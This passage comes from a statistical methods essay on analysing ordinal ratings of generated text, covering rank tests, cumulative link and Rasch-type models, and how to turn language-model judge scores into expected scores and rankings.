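Category counts can't separate uneven texts from disagreement between raters, as the three patterns with 400 ratings showed. To tell them apart, the researcher needs at least two ratings of some texts. Suppose two people rate each of 50 texts by B, and the variance of the two ratings of a text is 0.90 on average. This disagreement adds half of that, 0.45, to the variance of the texts' averages. If that variance is 1.06, the remaining 0.61 reflects real differences between texts. The total variance is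 then 0.61 + 0.90 = 1.51, with about 40% from the texts and 60% from the raters.

This conflicts with another recommendation by Riley and colleagues. They found that, for a fixed budget, rating more translations once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Their advice suits a study that only has to rank systems, but one that also has to explain the spread in ratings could collect single ratings for most texts and several for a random subset.

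Publishing every rating, labelled with the text, the system and an anonymous rater ID, lets readers calculate all these figures themselves. Riley and colleagues did so for nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages.

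## Analyses that use only the order of the categories

Several ways of comparing systems give the same result whatever numbers the researcher assigns to the categories. Some can be calculated by hand in a minute from the category counts. The most detailed are statistical models, which require the individual ratings and make their own assumptions. The invented systems A and B, with averages of 3.6 and 3.7, illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of each method.

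### Medians and shares

The median, the category that contains the middle rating, is "good" for both A and B. Because there are only five categories, competing systems will often have the same median. The median can also change abruptly. If eleven of A's "good" ratings became "fair", its median would fall by a whole category but its average by only 0.11.

The share of ratings in the top two categories is more sensitive and just as easy to explain. It is 60% for A and 65% for B. With 100 independent ratings each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so B's lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

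This share is the average rating when the five categories are coded 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. It doesn't assume equal spacing, but the researcher has to choose a boundary, and differences between categories on the same side of it no longer count. Whether system A or B leads depends on the boundary. As with any declared codes, the researcher should choose it before seeing the results and for a practical reason, for example that editors will publish only texts rated "good" or better.

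### The chance that one system's rating is higher

Another comparison uses all five categories. Draw one rating of A and one of B at random, and ask how often B's is higher. If *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the two systems' shares in category *k*, then:

P(B higher) = *b*₂*a*₁ + *b*₃(*a*₁ + *a*₂) + *b*₄(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃) + *b*₅(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)

A has no "very poor" ratings, so the first term is zero. The others are 0.20 × 0.10, 0.35 × 0.40 and 0.30 × 0.90, which add up to 0.43. The same calculation in the other direction gives A the higher rating in 30% of pairs. The remaining 27% are ties.

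Statisticians often add half of the ties to the wins and call the result the probability of superiority. For B it is 0.43 + 0.135, or 0.565, where 0.5 would mean that neither system tends to get the higher rating. The wins, losses and ties are worth reporting too, because 0.565 could also come from a comparison with hardly any ties.

The method assumes nothing about distances, so a win by one category counts as much as a win by four. As a result, three systems can beat one another in a circle:

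| System | Ratings | Average | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| H | All "fair" | 3.0 | Beats J in 60% of pairs |
| J | 60% "poor", 40% "very good" | 3.2 | Beats K in 64% of pairs |
| K | 40% "very poor", 60% "good" | 2.8 | Beats H in 60% of pairs |

Averages can't form such a circle. A researcher who wants a single ranking of many systems may therefore not get one from pairwise probabilities.

### Rank tests

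The Mann-Whitney test checks whether the difference between wins and losses is larger than chance would explain. It ranks all 200 ratings from lowest to highest and gives tied ratings the average of their ranks. The ten "very poor" ratings share ranks 1 to 10, so each gets 5.5. Ratings in the other four categories get 18, 50.5, 118 and 180.5. A's average rank is 94 and B's is 107, which gives a p-value of 0.09, compared with 0.50 from a t-test on the codes.

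The two tests differ so much because the ranks are themselves a numerical coding of the categories. Rescaled to run from 1 to 5, they are 1, 1.29, 2.03, 3.57 and 5. The gap between the two lowest categories is small because few ratings fall in them, so B's "very poor" ratings count little against it. Giving the categories different numbers in the same order can't change these ranks, but a different mix of ratings can. A rank test therefore avoids assuming equal spacing but still gives some boundaries between categories more weight than others.

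Some rank tests do use the distances between codes. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, ranks the differences between paired ratings, such as one person's ratings of A and B for the same prompt. Suppose B gets 5 and A gets 3 for one prompt, while B gets 1 and A gets 2 for another. B wins the first by 2 and loses the second by 1, so the win gets the higher rank. If the researcher recodes "very poor" from 1 to −1, B loses the second by 3, and the loss gets the higher rank.

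The aligned rank transform, a method for studies with several factors, has the same problem because it subtracts averages before ranking. The table groups the common tests using Syiem and Velloso's classification and adds the sign test.

| Design | Tests that use only order | Tests that use differences of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings of each system | Mann-Whitney, Kruskal-Wallis, Dunn | |
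| Paired or repeated ratings | Sign test, Friedman, Nemenyi | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Several factors | | Aligned rank transform |

The sign test uses only the number of pairs in which each system scored higher. The Kruskal-Wallis test extends the Mann-Whitney test to three or more systems, and the Friedman test ranks the systems separately within each rater or text. The Mann-Whitney test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, so it is easily confused with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

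### What researchers in a neighbouring field use

Human-computer interaction researchers often overlook these distinctions. Syiem and Velloso reviewed papers drawn at random from 558 in the field that mentioned "questionnaire" or "Likert", and found that 61% of tests on ordinal data relied on distances between categories.

Non-parametric tests outnumbered parametric ones by more than two to one, so most researchers were apparently trying to avoid strong assumptions. But many of these tests still depend on the distances between categories: 93 used the aligned rank transform and 61 were signed-rank tests. Some papers were inconsistent within a single analysis, since the most common follow-up to a Friedman test, which uses only order, was the signed-rank test.

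The sample contained only 28 models, of which 13 were linear and ten were cumulative link models, the kind that Syiem and Velloso recommend. Their review counts how often methods were used, so it doesn't show how many uses were mistakes or how many conclusions would change with another test.

In a study by Fitton and colleagues, people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality. The original analysis of variance found no significant differences between four ways of learning on any of nine workload questions. A reanalysis of the published data with ordinal models found two significant differences, in physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037), both between people who did the task themselves and people who watched an avatar that looked like them.

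This is weak evidence that the original analysis missed something. Nine questions with three comparisons each make 27 tests, and at the 5% level one or two would be significant by chance. For physical demand, a Kruskal-Wallis test of the same two groups also found no significant difference.

### The cumulative link mixed model

Rank tests handle one comparison at a time. A cumulative link mixed model can handle several systems, raters and texts together. It extends the ordered-probit model:

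P(rating ≤ *k*) = Φ(τₖ − β*x* − *u* − *v*)

Here *x* is 0 for system A and 1 for system B, and β is the system effect, the amount by which B's latent quality exceeds A's. The rater effect *u* is positive for a generous rater and negative for a severe one. The text effect *v* is positive for a text that people like more than the system's other texts.

The model treats the rater and text effects as random effects, drawn from two normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the width of each distribution. A rater who judged only a few texts therefore gets an estimate close to the average, unless the ratings are strong evidence otherwise. If raters also disagree about which system is better, the researcher can let β vary between them.

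In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) recommend publishing the equivalent of these text effects for collections of rated words or images. They simulated 100 items with 25 ratings each under five arrangements of the thresholds. The model recovered the distances between items under every arrangement, while average codes did so only when the thresholds were evenly spaced. The averages still kept the items largely in order, and Taylor and colleagues accept that averages are enough for someone who wants only a ranking.

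### From the output to category probabilities

One of Syiem and Velloso's worked examples uses a five-point question about how useful the virtual-reality training was. The estimated thresholds for people who did the task themselves are −2.59, −1.88, −1.14 and −0.25. The coefficient for people who watched an avatar that barely resembled them is −0.49, with a standard error of 0.31 and a p-value of 0.12. The watchers found the training less useful by about half a standard deviation on the latent scale, but the difference could be due to chance.

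For the watchers, subtracting −0.49 from each threshold gives −2.10, −1.39, −0.65 and 0.25. Applying Φ to these values shows that 2% of answers should be in the first category, 8% in the first two, 26% in the first three and 60% in the first four. The differences between successive percentages, starting from 0% and ending at 100%, are the category probabilities.

| Category | Did the task: model | Did the task: observed | Watched: model | Watched: observed |
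|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| 4 | 28% | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 5 | 60% | 62% | 40% | 35% |

Skipping this last step easily leads to errors. Under the model, the watchers' most likely answer is 5, because the top category takes in everything above the last threshold. Syiem and Velloso infer that it is 4, because the watchers' latent mean lies between the third and fourth thresholds.

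A second example, based on data from Chen and colleagues, adds random effects for participants. Thirty people exercised with a display whose height was fixed, adjusted by hand or adjusted automatically, and rated the physical demand from 0 to 10. Adjusting the height by hand raised latent demand by 0.76 compared with automatic adjustment (p = 0.008). The standard deviation of the participant effects was 1.37, so people differed from one another more than these two conditions did.

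The threshold between 6 and 7 is 0.38. For a participant with an effect of zero, the chance of a rating of 7 or more is therefore 35% with automatic adjustment and 65% with adjustment by hand. The shares for the whole population are 41% and 59%, calculated by dividing the distance to the threshold by √(1 + 1.37²), or about 1.69, before applying Φ. Only the population shares describe the ratings that a new group of people would give.

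#### Odds ratios

Ordinal models often use a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient then gives an odds ratio. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) had 150 people rate answers by therapists and by three language models on five-point agreement items. The coefficient for Gemini compared with ChatGPT was −1.16, an odds ratio of 0.31, so Gemini's odds of a result above any given category were about 31% of ChatGPT's.

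This figure applies only to people who had never had therapy, because the model let the difference between Gemini and ChatGPT vary with therapy experience. For people with less than a year of therapy, adding the interaction of 1.75 gives 0.59, an odds ratio of 1.8 in Gemini's favour.

Wang and colleagues subtracted the code for the therapist's answer from the code for the language model's answer, then fitted an ordinal model to the differences, treating the values from −4 to 4 as ordered categories. The subtraction counts an improvement from 1 to 2 the same as one from 4 to 5, so it assumes equal spacing before the ordinal analysis begins. They could have avoided this by fitting the model to the original ratings, with the writer as a predictor and the question as a random effect.

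### Why a shift alone doesn't fit A and B

The standard model represents the difference between systems A and B with one coefficient, which shifts all of B's latent quality up or down. No such shift can reproduce their crossing shares.

The model without random effects, fitted to their 200 ratings, estimates B's lead at 0.20, with a standard error of 0.15. Its predictions are poor, even though the coefficient looks unremarkable.

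| | A: "very poor" | B: "very poor" | A: "very good" | B: "very good" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Observed | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Shift only | 6% | 4% | 17% | 23% |
| Shift and spread | 1% | 8% | 9% | 31% |

The model with only a shift predicts more "very poor" texts from A than from B, although all the texts actually rated "very poor" came from B. The last row comes from a model that also estimates the spread of B's latent quality, with A's spread fixed at 1.

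This second model fits far better (p < 0.001 for the improvement). B's latent mean is now 0.39 higher than A's (95% interval −0.07 to 0.85), and its standard deviation is 1.9 times A's (95% interval 1.4 to 2.4). The ratings are therefore good evidence that B is more variable, but weak evidence that it is better on average.

Using a separate coefficient for each boundary is more flexible still. B's share of ratings above "poor" is then 0.25 standard deviations lower than A's, but its share above "fair" is 0.13 higher and its share above "good" is 0.76 higher. The difference above "very poor" has no finite estimate, because A has no ratings in that category. These figures may be more useful than a single effect to someone who wants to know where two systems differ, but they no longer give a single ranking.

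Adding a spread parameter makes a mixed model slower to fit. Taylor and colleagues fitted mixed models with and without varying spreads to about 81,000 ratings of how similar pairs of letters look. The model with varying spreads took several hours and the simpler one took a couple of minutes, but their estimates of average similarity correlated at 0.997. This supports using the simpler model to rank thousands of very different items, but it is weaker support for using it to compare two systems as close as A and B.

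### Models that estimate rater severity

Educational testing has produced related models in which the severity of each rater is a main result. In a many-facet Rasch model, each influence on a rating is a "facet" with its own estimate. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for summaries rated in five categories on several dimensions, such as coherence:

log[P(category *k* + 1) / P(category *k*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τₖ

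Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on that dimension, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving from category *k* to the next. The left side compares two neighbouring categories, whereas a cumulative model compares all the categories up to a boundary with all those above it.

Suppose a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) is choosing between "fair" and "good", and the right side equals 0.5. The odds of "good" are *e*^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, so the rater chooses it 62% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right side is −0.5, and the rater chooses "good" 38% of the time. This model allows for the possibility that a rater gave low ratings because the texts were bad, which subtracting each rater's average does not.

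The model can separate severity from quality only if different raters rate some of the same texts. If one group rates only A and another rates only B, we can't tell from the data whether low ratings of A come from poor texts or severe raters.

The formula also gives every rater the same thresholds, so a severe rater differs from a lenient one by the same amount at every boundary. A rater who avoids both ends of the scale doesn't fit this description. *Rating the Raters* compared nine language models with human raters and found that they differed in how they used the categories as well as in severity.

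A graded response model can allow for both. It is a cumulative model that psychologists developed for test questions, but a researcher can put raters in the place of the questions:

P(rating > *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ)))

Each rater has four thresholds, *b*₁ to *b*₄, and a discrimination, *a*. A severe rater has high thresholds. A rater with low discrimination responds only weakly to differences in quality. With five estimates per rater, 20 raters require 100, compared with about 24 severities and thresholds in the Rasch model. A study in which each person rates ten texts has too little data to estimate that many.

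### Dominance across ratings and metrics

Researchers often have both human ratings and automatic metrics, whose values are ordinary numbers. To average the two, they would have to assign numbers to the rating categories and choose a weight for the metric. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, compare systems without doing either.

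The researchers had a language model continue each of 50 passages in five ways, using different methods of choosing the next word. Adding a human-written continuation of each passage made 300 texts. Two of the researchers rated them all from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. An automatic metric called Q\*Text combined measures of predictability, variety and coherence. The rating labels were "very poor", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent". Equal spacing would have been an especially doubtful assumption because there was no "poor" between "very poor" and "fair".

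The method considers every way of scoring texts that meets two conditions:

- A text that is at least as good on both ratings and the metric must get at least as high a score.
- If two texts are at least as far apart on the metric as another two, and their ratings enclose the ratings of the other two, their scores must be at least as far apart.

One system dominates another if its expected score is at least as high under every such way of scoring. With a single human rating and no metric, this is the same as first-order dominance, so neither A nor B dominates the other. Garces Arias and colleagues use "the front" to mean the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates.

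To test whether human writing belongs to the front, they compared it with each of the five methods. For each pair, they found the way of scoring least favourable to the human texts and used a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to see how large a difference chance would produce. All five comparisons were significant at the 5% level. They concluded that none of the methods makes human writing redundant, which is a weaker claim than that the human texts were better.

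The conclusion would hold if one of the 50 passages had come from an unrelated source, but not if two had. More criteria also make dominance harder to establish, because one text has to do at least as well as another on all of them. Each of the two raters counted as a separate criterion, and they agreed only fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten raters would hardly ever all rate one text at least as high as another. The method suits studies meant to rule out clearly inferior systems, but it will often leave several systems unranked.

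### Objections to ordinal models

Ordinal models assume that latent quality is a single continuous quantity whose distribution has a known shape, rather than that the categories are equally spaced. Taylor and colleagues tested the assumption about shape by simulating latent distributions that were flat, lopsided or had two peaks. The model still recovered the relative positions of 100 items better than averages did. But each simulation used the same shape for all the items, so the test doesn't cover two systems whose distributions differ in shape. For such systems, the order of the latent means can depend on the shape the model assumes, as Bond and Lang argued about happiness.

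The results are also harder to explain. A lead of 0.1 on a five-point scale seems meaningful, even if that is partly an illusion, while 0.39 latent standard deviations means little to most readers. Odds ratios are just as hard to explain and are easily misread as ratios of probabilities. Syiem and Velloso describe an odds ratio of 0.30 as people being 70% less likely to report higher demand, but the 70% reduction is in the odds, not the probability. If 50% of the comparison group is above a category, an odds ratio of 0.30 lowers the share to 23%, a reduction of about half. If 90% is above it, the share falls to 73%, a reduction of about a fifth. Converting the results into category percentages avoids the problem.

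Ordinal models are hard to fit to small samples. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 23 therapists but did not fit an ordinal model to their ratings, because the estimates would have been too unstable. Chen and colleagues could estimate only seven of the ten thresholds for their eleven-category question, because some categories had no answers. If every rating of a system is in the top category, the data put no upper limit on its latent quality, and the software may return a huge estimate or none at all. Bayesian versions limit such estimates by starting from a range of plausible values, which the researcher has to justify.

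None of these objections applies to category shares or the probability of superiority. In a small study with one rating per text, these may be the only ordinal analyses the data can support.

### Reporting a mean and an ordinal analysis together

Taylor and colleagues advise researchers to publish estimates from an ordinal model beside the usual means and standard deviations, partly so that others can compare the results with older studies. The same approach works for text generators. A report on A and B could give this table, with 95% intervals in brackets:

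| | A | B | B compared with A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of the codes 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | +0.10 (−0.19 to 0.39) |
| "Good" or better | 60% | 65% | +5 points (−8 to 18) |
| "Very poor" | 0% | 10% | +10 points (4 to 17) |
| Higher rating in a random pair | 30% | 43% | +13 points (−2 to 28) |
| Latent mean | 0 | 0.39 | +0.39 (−0.07 to 0.85) |
| Latent standard deviation | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 times (1.4 to 2.4) |

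These intervals assume independent ratings. If the same people rated many texts, the researcher should take the latent estimates from a mixed model and calculate the other intervals by resampling raters and texts. The researcher should also report the link function, whether the model allowed the spreads to differ, and the thresholds, so that readers can work out the category probabilities.

The researcher should decide before collecting the ratings which row to use for the main question. If the mean and the ordinal analysis disagree, the category shares usually show why, and the researcher should report the disagreement instead of choosing the more convenient result. For A and B, the text could read: "B had a slightly higher average, but neither the average nor the ordinal analysis shows that it is better overall. B's quality varied more, and B produced all ten of the texts rated 'very poor'."

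## Averages of scores given by language models

In 2025, language models judged the output in almost half of the text-generation papers that Yang and colleagues examined. Researchers often ask the model for a number from 1 to 5 and average the answers, as they would with human ratings. A model can also give a probability for each category. Some researchers use these probabilities as weights to average the category numbers into a score for each text, and then average over texts. They therefore treat the categories as numbers even when scoring a single text.

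### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and a digit such as 4 is usually a single token. Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks only for a score from 1 to 5, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the five digits and rescale them to add up to 1.

One option is to keep only the most likely digit, which is what the model writes if the software always picks the most probable token. Another is to calculate the expected score, the average of the codes weighted by their probabilities:

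expected score = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

G-Eval, an evaluation method from 2023, rated texts by their expected score. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), its developers noted the benefits of the expected score but did not compare it with the most likely score.

Suppose a judge puts half its probability on 2 and half on 4 for one text, and all its probability on 3 for another. Both texts get an expected score of 3.0. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how much a single number can leave out. The two expected scores are equal only if the gap between the codes for 2 and 3 equals the gap between the codes for 3 and 4. With the codes from van Praag's number experiment (1, 1.58, 2.97, 3.98 and 5), the first text gets 2.78 and the second 2.97. The most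 likely score separates the two texts, but it is unstable for the first because a tiny change in the probabilities can switch it between 2 and 4.

When the model's probabilities for each score are unavailable, researchers can ask it the same question several times and average the answers. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight answers for each text and treats their mean as an estimate of the expected score.

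### Averaging within a judgement and across texts

An expected score averages the possible ratings of one text, weighted by the judge's probabilities, while a system average combines the scores of many texts. Suppose a judge puts all its probability on 2 for half of system L's texts and on 4 for the other half, but splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 for every text from system M. Both systems average 3.0, but the ratings vary between texts for L and within the judgement of each text for M.

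If we average the probabilities over the texts, L and M both have 50% on 2 and 50% on 4. Multiplying these averaged probabilities by the codes gives the same 3.0 as averaging the expected scores. The averaged probabilities can therefore replace category shares when a researcher checks whether another coding would reverse a ranking. This check requires saving the probabilities as well as the expected scores, because an expected score of 3.0 can come from a 3 or from a mixture of 2 and 4, which can score differently under another coding.

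Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise within judgements but not the error from rating a limited number of texts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of over 10,000 judgements with 50 trials per question, noise within the judge accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. If the rest came from differences between texts, averaging eight answers per text would reduce the standard error of a system average by about 22%. Rating twice as many texts once each would reduce it by 29%, with a quarter as many judgements.

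Repeated trials help more when a researcher wants to know which of two particular texts is better. By the same paper's estimate, a benchmark of 100 questions with one trial each produces about 14 wrong pairwise outcomes, and a majority vote over 11 trials cuts this to about five.

### Which score agrees best with people

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared ways of getting a score from a model on a five-point scale. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rated responses from BiGGen Bench, which covers nine kinds of task and has detailed scoring criteria. For each response, the researchers took one rating generated from the model's most likely tokens. They also sampled five ratings and combined them by majority vote, median or mean.

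With the full instructions, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.635 for the single answer, 0.647 for the majority vote, 0.648 for the median and 0.666 for the mean. The mean correlated best in all 12 combinations of judge and prompt that Yamauchi and colleagues tested, though usually by only a few hundredths. They attribute this to the mean's finer distinctions. If a judge's answers alternate between 4 and 5, the mean can be near 4.5, but the median or majority vote has to be either 4 or 5.

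Wang and colleagues tested four judges on pairs of texts where the preferred one was known. They asked for scores from 1 to 9, or in some conditions for a direct preference, and found that the mean beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows part of a more detailed comparison, in which the judge scored each text separately without writing any reasoning first. The figures are percentages of pairs the judge ordered correctly, with a tie counting as half.

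| Comparison based on | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most likely score | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Median | 84.6 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 81.4 |

Most of the mean's advantage over the most likely score on RewardBench comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean ordered 72% of those pairs correctly. Since ties receive half credit, this adds 3.7 percentage points, nearly all of the 4-point difference. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

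Having the judge write out its reasoning before scoring narrowed the distribution of scores, so the mean and the most likely score became closer. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the mean's lead over the most likely score fell from 4.0 points to 2.3.

In a 2026 comparison using five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, Liu and colleagues also found that expected scores usually agreed with people's ratings better than the most likely scores did. Each range did best for at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset. The judges were all fairly small models, with about 7 to 12 billion parameters.

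### Why agreement is not evidence of equal spacing

The last row of the table is the best evidence that equal spacing does not explain why the mean performs well. The probability of superiority uses only the order of the scores, yet its results never differ from the mean's by more than 0.4 points. Both methods use all the probabilities, while using only the most likely score discards most of them.

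Discarding them can even reverse a ranking that no coding could reverse:

| System | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Q | 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 3 | 3.9 |

If the judge gives these probabilities for every text, Q has first-order dominance over N, but N ranks higher by most likely score. When a researcher switches to the expected score and finds better agreement with people, the improvement may come simply from removing errors like this one.

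Liu and colleagues show that if a judge's probabilities match the distribution of human ratings, the expected score, which is the mean weighted by those probabilities, predicts the ratings with the smallest possible average squared error. This holds for any numbers assigned to the categories, even 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, as long as the error is measured on the same scale. The best score to use depends on how error is measured, since the most likely score gives the most exact matches. The condition is also hard to meet, because a probability of 50% on "good" does not necessarily mean that half of human raters would choose "good".

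Finally, comparing a model's coded scores with coded human ratings can't reveal a distortion that both share. If people and the model both treat the step from 1 to 2 as small, their scores can agree perfectly while the codes misrepresent the distances in quality. Recalculating the expected scores with several codings would show how much the agreement depends on the codes, but not what the true distances are.

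### Ordinal models of judge scores

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 apply ordinal models to scores from language-model judges. Only one shows a change in the ranking of systems, and that change came from correcting the judge's biases in pairwise comparisons, not from dropping the assumption of equal spacing between categories.

#### One judge, several versions of a prompt

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use the graded response model with versions of a prompt in place of raters. The four versions are the original prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own thresholds and discrimination, but all four share one estimate of each text's latent quality.

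They tested seven judges on summaries, dialogue, chatbot responses and images. For each version of the prompt, they measured how much latent quality varied among texts with the same rating. They then divided the standard deviation of this figure across versions by its mean, and counted values below 0.1 as acceptable. They also required at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to come from differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

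No judge met both standards on every criterion. On the SummEval summaries, GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency between prompts was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for factual consistency. A judge's stability can therefore vary widely between criteria, even on the same texts.

The latent quality in this model is whatever a judge's answers to four nearly identical prompts have in common. A judge that always overrates long texts could pass both tests, so Choi and colleagues compare the judges with people separately. Their main results are about individual texts and don't include a ranking of systems by average score.

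#### Separate thresholds for people and models

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, link a judge's scores to human ratings without assuming that they have the same thresholds. Their method has three steps:

1. Obtain the judge's probability for each category, from the token probabilities or from 50 sampled answers.
2. Find a latent score for each text, and one set of thresholds for the judge, that reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible.
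3. Fit an ordinal model that predicts the human ratings from the latent scores, with a separate set of thresholds for people.

The second step uses the whole distribution, so it doesn't have to reduce a text with half the probability on 2 and half on 4 to an average of 3. But if the thresholds make 3 a wide category, a single latent score can't reproduce that split well. This poor fit is one form of the misspecification that Maia Polo and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

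Researchers tested six language-model judges on 2,780 rated responses from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous chatbots. Scores adjusted using between 20 and 320 human labels predicted human judgements better than the judges' raw probabilities. A version of the method that ignored the order of the categories also performed well, so the result doesn't show that the order mattered.

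The statistical model can also include features of the text that people and judges weigh differently. On BiGGen Bench, all six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people's ratings would predict. A system that writes long responses could therefore rank lower when a language model replaces human raters, but the paper measures these differences for individual responses and doesn't report whether the ranking of systems changed.

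#### Deciding when to stop collecting scores

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method developed at the UK AI Security Institute that uses an ordinal model to reduce computation. The method updates its estimates as scores arrive and stops testing once they are precise enough. For ordered categories, it estimates the most common category rather than the mean, and stops when that category is clear or when it has measured the spread of the scores precisely enough to show that no category stands out.

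In the ordinal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 200 writing tasks ten times each, and each attempt received a score from 0 to 10. Pilditch varied the maximum response length to produce low, medium and high scores. Stopping early would have avoided 57% to 92% of the 2,000 attempts and changed the overall score by an average of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That overall score is an average of the codes, so this check shows that stopping early preserves the average, not that the average is right. The ordinal tests also used a single model, so there was no ranking of models that could change. The most common category would not help much with close comparisons such as the one between A and B, where it is "good" for both.

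#### The argument that more data cannot help

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make the strongest claim, that treating ordinal scores as interval data "produces systematic inversions in estimated effects" and that more data cannot fix this. They cite Liddell and Kruschke for the inversions and do not test for them in scores given by language models.

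More data would not fix an inversion like the one that puts C above D. But averaging doesn't always produce inversions. For example, it doesn't when the systems have equal spreads.

Katoch and colleagues ranked systems on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, with a statistical model that combines GPT-4's pairwise choices with its scores for single responses. The model also corrects for the order of the responses, their length and a preference for models from the judge's own provider. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the ranking from an ordinary analysis of the pairwise choices, which means that about one pair of systems in ten changed order if there were no ties.

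Since the uncorrected ranking came from pairwise choices, the change is not evidence about averaging five categories. It is also unclear which ranking is better, because there was no independent ranking to compare them with. Models from the judge's own provider moved up the most after the corrections, although removing favouritism alone should have moved them down. The other corrections may explain this.

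In simulations with 30 systems, the combined model recovered the true order better than simple averages or win rates did, especially when the systems didn't all face the same opponents or judges. Because the model both treats ratings as ordered categories and corrects for severity and other biases, the simulations don't show how much of the simple averages' error came from treating the categories as equally spaced.

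### Whether human thresholds apply to a model judge

Thresholds estimated from human ratings may not describe a model judge. Mistral Large, for example, used the top category for the SummEval summaries far less often than the experts did. If a judge never uses a category, some of its thresholds can't be estimated, so Choi and colleagues compared judges by the latent quality of the texts in each judge's highest and lowest categories.

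In nearly every case, the two groups of texts were further apart for the model than for people. This may mean that the model's extreme categories start further from the middle. It could also mean that the human ratings were noisier, because noise mixes good and bad texts within each category.

Van Praag's measurements are no better guide to a model's scores, because they concern verbal labels, and a prompt for a model judge may instead contain only the digits 1 to 5 or a paragraph describing each score. The distances between scores would have to be estimated from that judge's own scores, with the same reservations about the distribution of latent quality as for people.

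The estimates might then hold for only one prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that most design choices had limited effects, but more detailed prompts made judgements harsher in an accuracy task, and a centred scale biased ratings in a toxicity task. The effects were larger for subjective or ambiguous material, which probably includes naturalness.

A harsher prompt can reverse a ranking even if it leaves every gap between thresholds unchanged. Suppose a judge has thresholds of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and a new prompt raises each of them by 1:

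| Thresholds | Average of C | Average of D | Leader |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 4.48 | 4.13 | C |
| 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 3.50 | 3.54 | D |

The texts and their latent quality are the same in both rows, but D loses less to the ceiling when the thresholds are higher.

Correlation with human ratings, the usual check, can miss a change in how severely a model scores. A model's consistency doesn't show that it agrees with people, either. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the evaluation criteria from the prompt, GPT-4o's agreement with itself over repeated answers stayed at 0.91, but its correlation with people fell from 0.67 to 0.59. They also found that describing only the scores 1 and 5 produced about as much agreement with people as describing all five, though the shorter rubric might still have moved the thresholds in between.

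More detailed instructions can make a judge less sensitive to small changes in wording. In the dialogue ratings that Choi and colleagues examined, GPT-4o's inconsistency on naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a more detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned before scoring. But the same reasoning step raised GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency from 0.21 to 0.47. Choi and colleagues treat a reordered rubric or a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

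A researcher who wants to replace human raters with a model should have both the humans and the model rate a sample of texts from every system, and fit separate thresholds for the exact model, prompt and rubric used in the main study. If any of these changes substantially, the model needs to rate the sample again, but the human ratings can be reused. Liu and colleagues also recommend reporting the score range and whether the scores came from token probabilities or written answers. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the model chose the middle category when it gave a 3.0, or whether the 3.0 is an average of very different categories.
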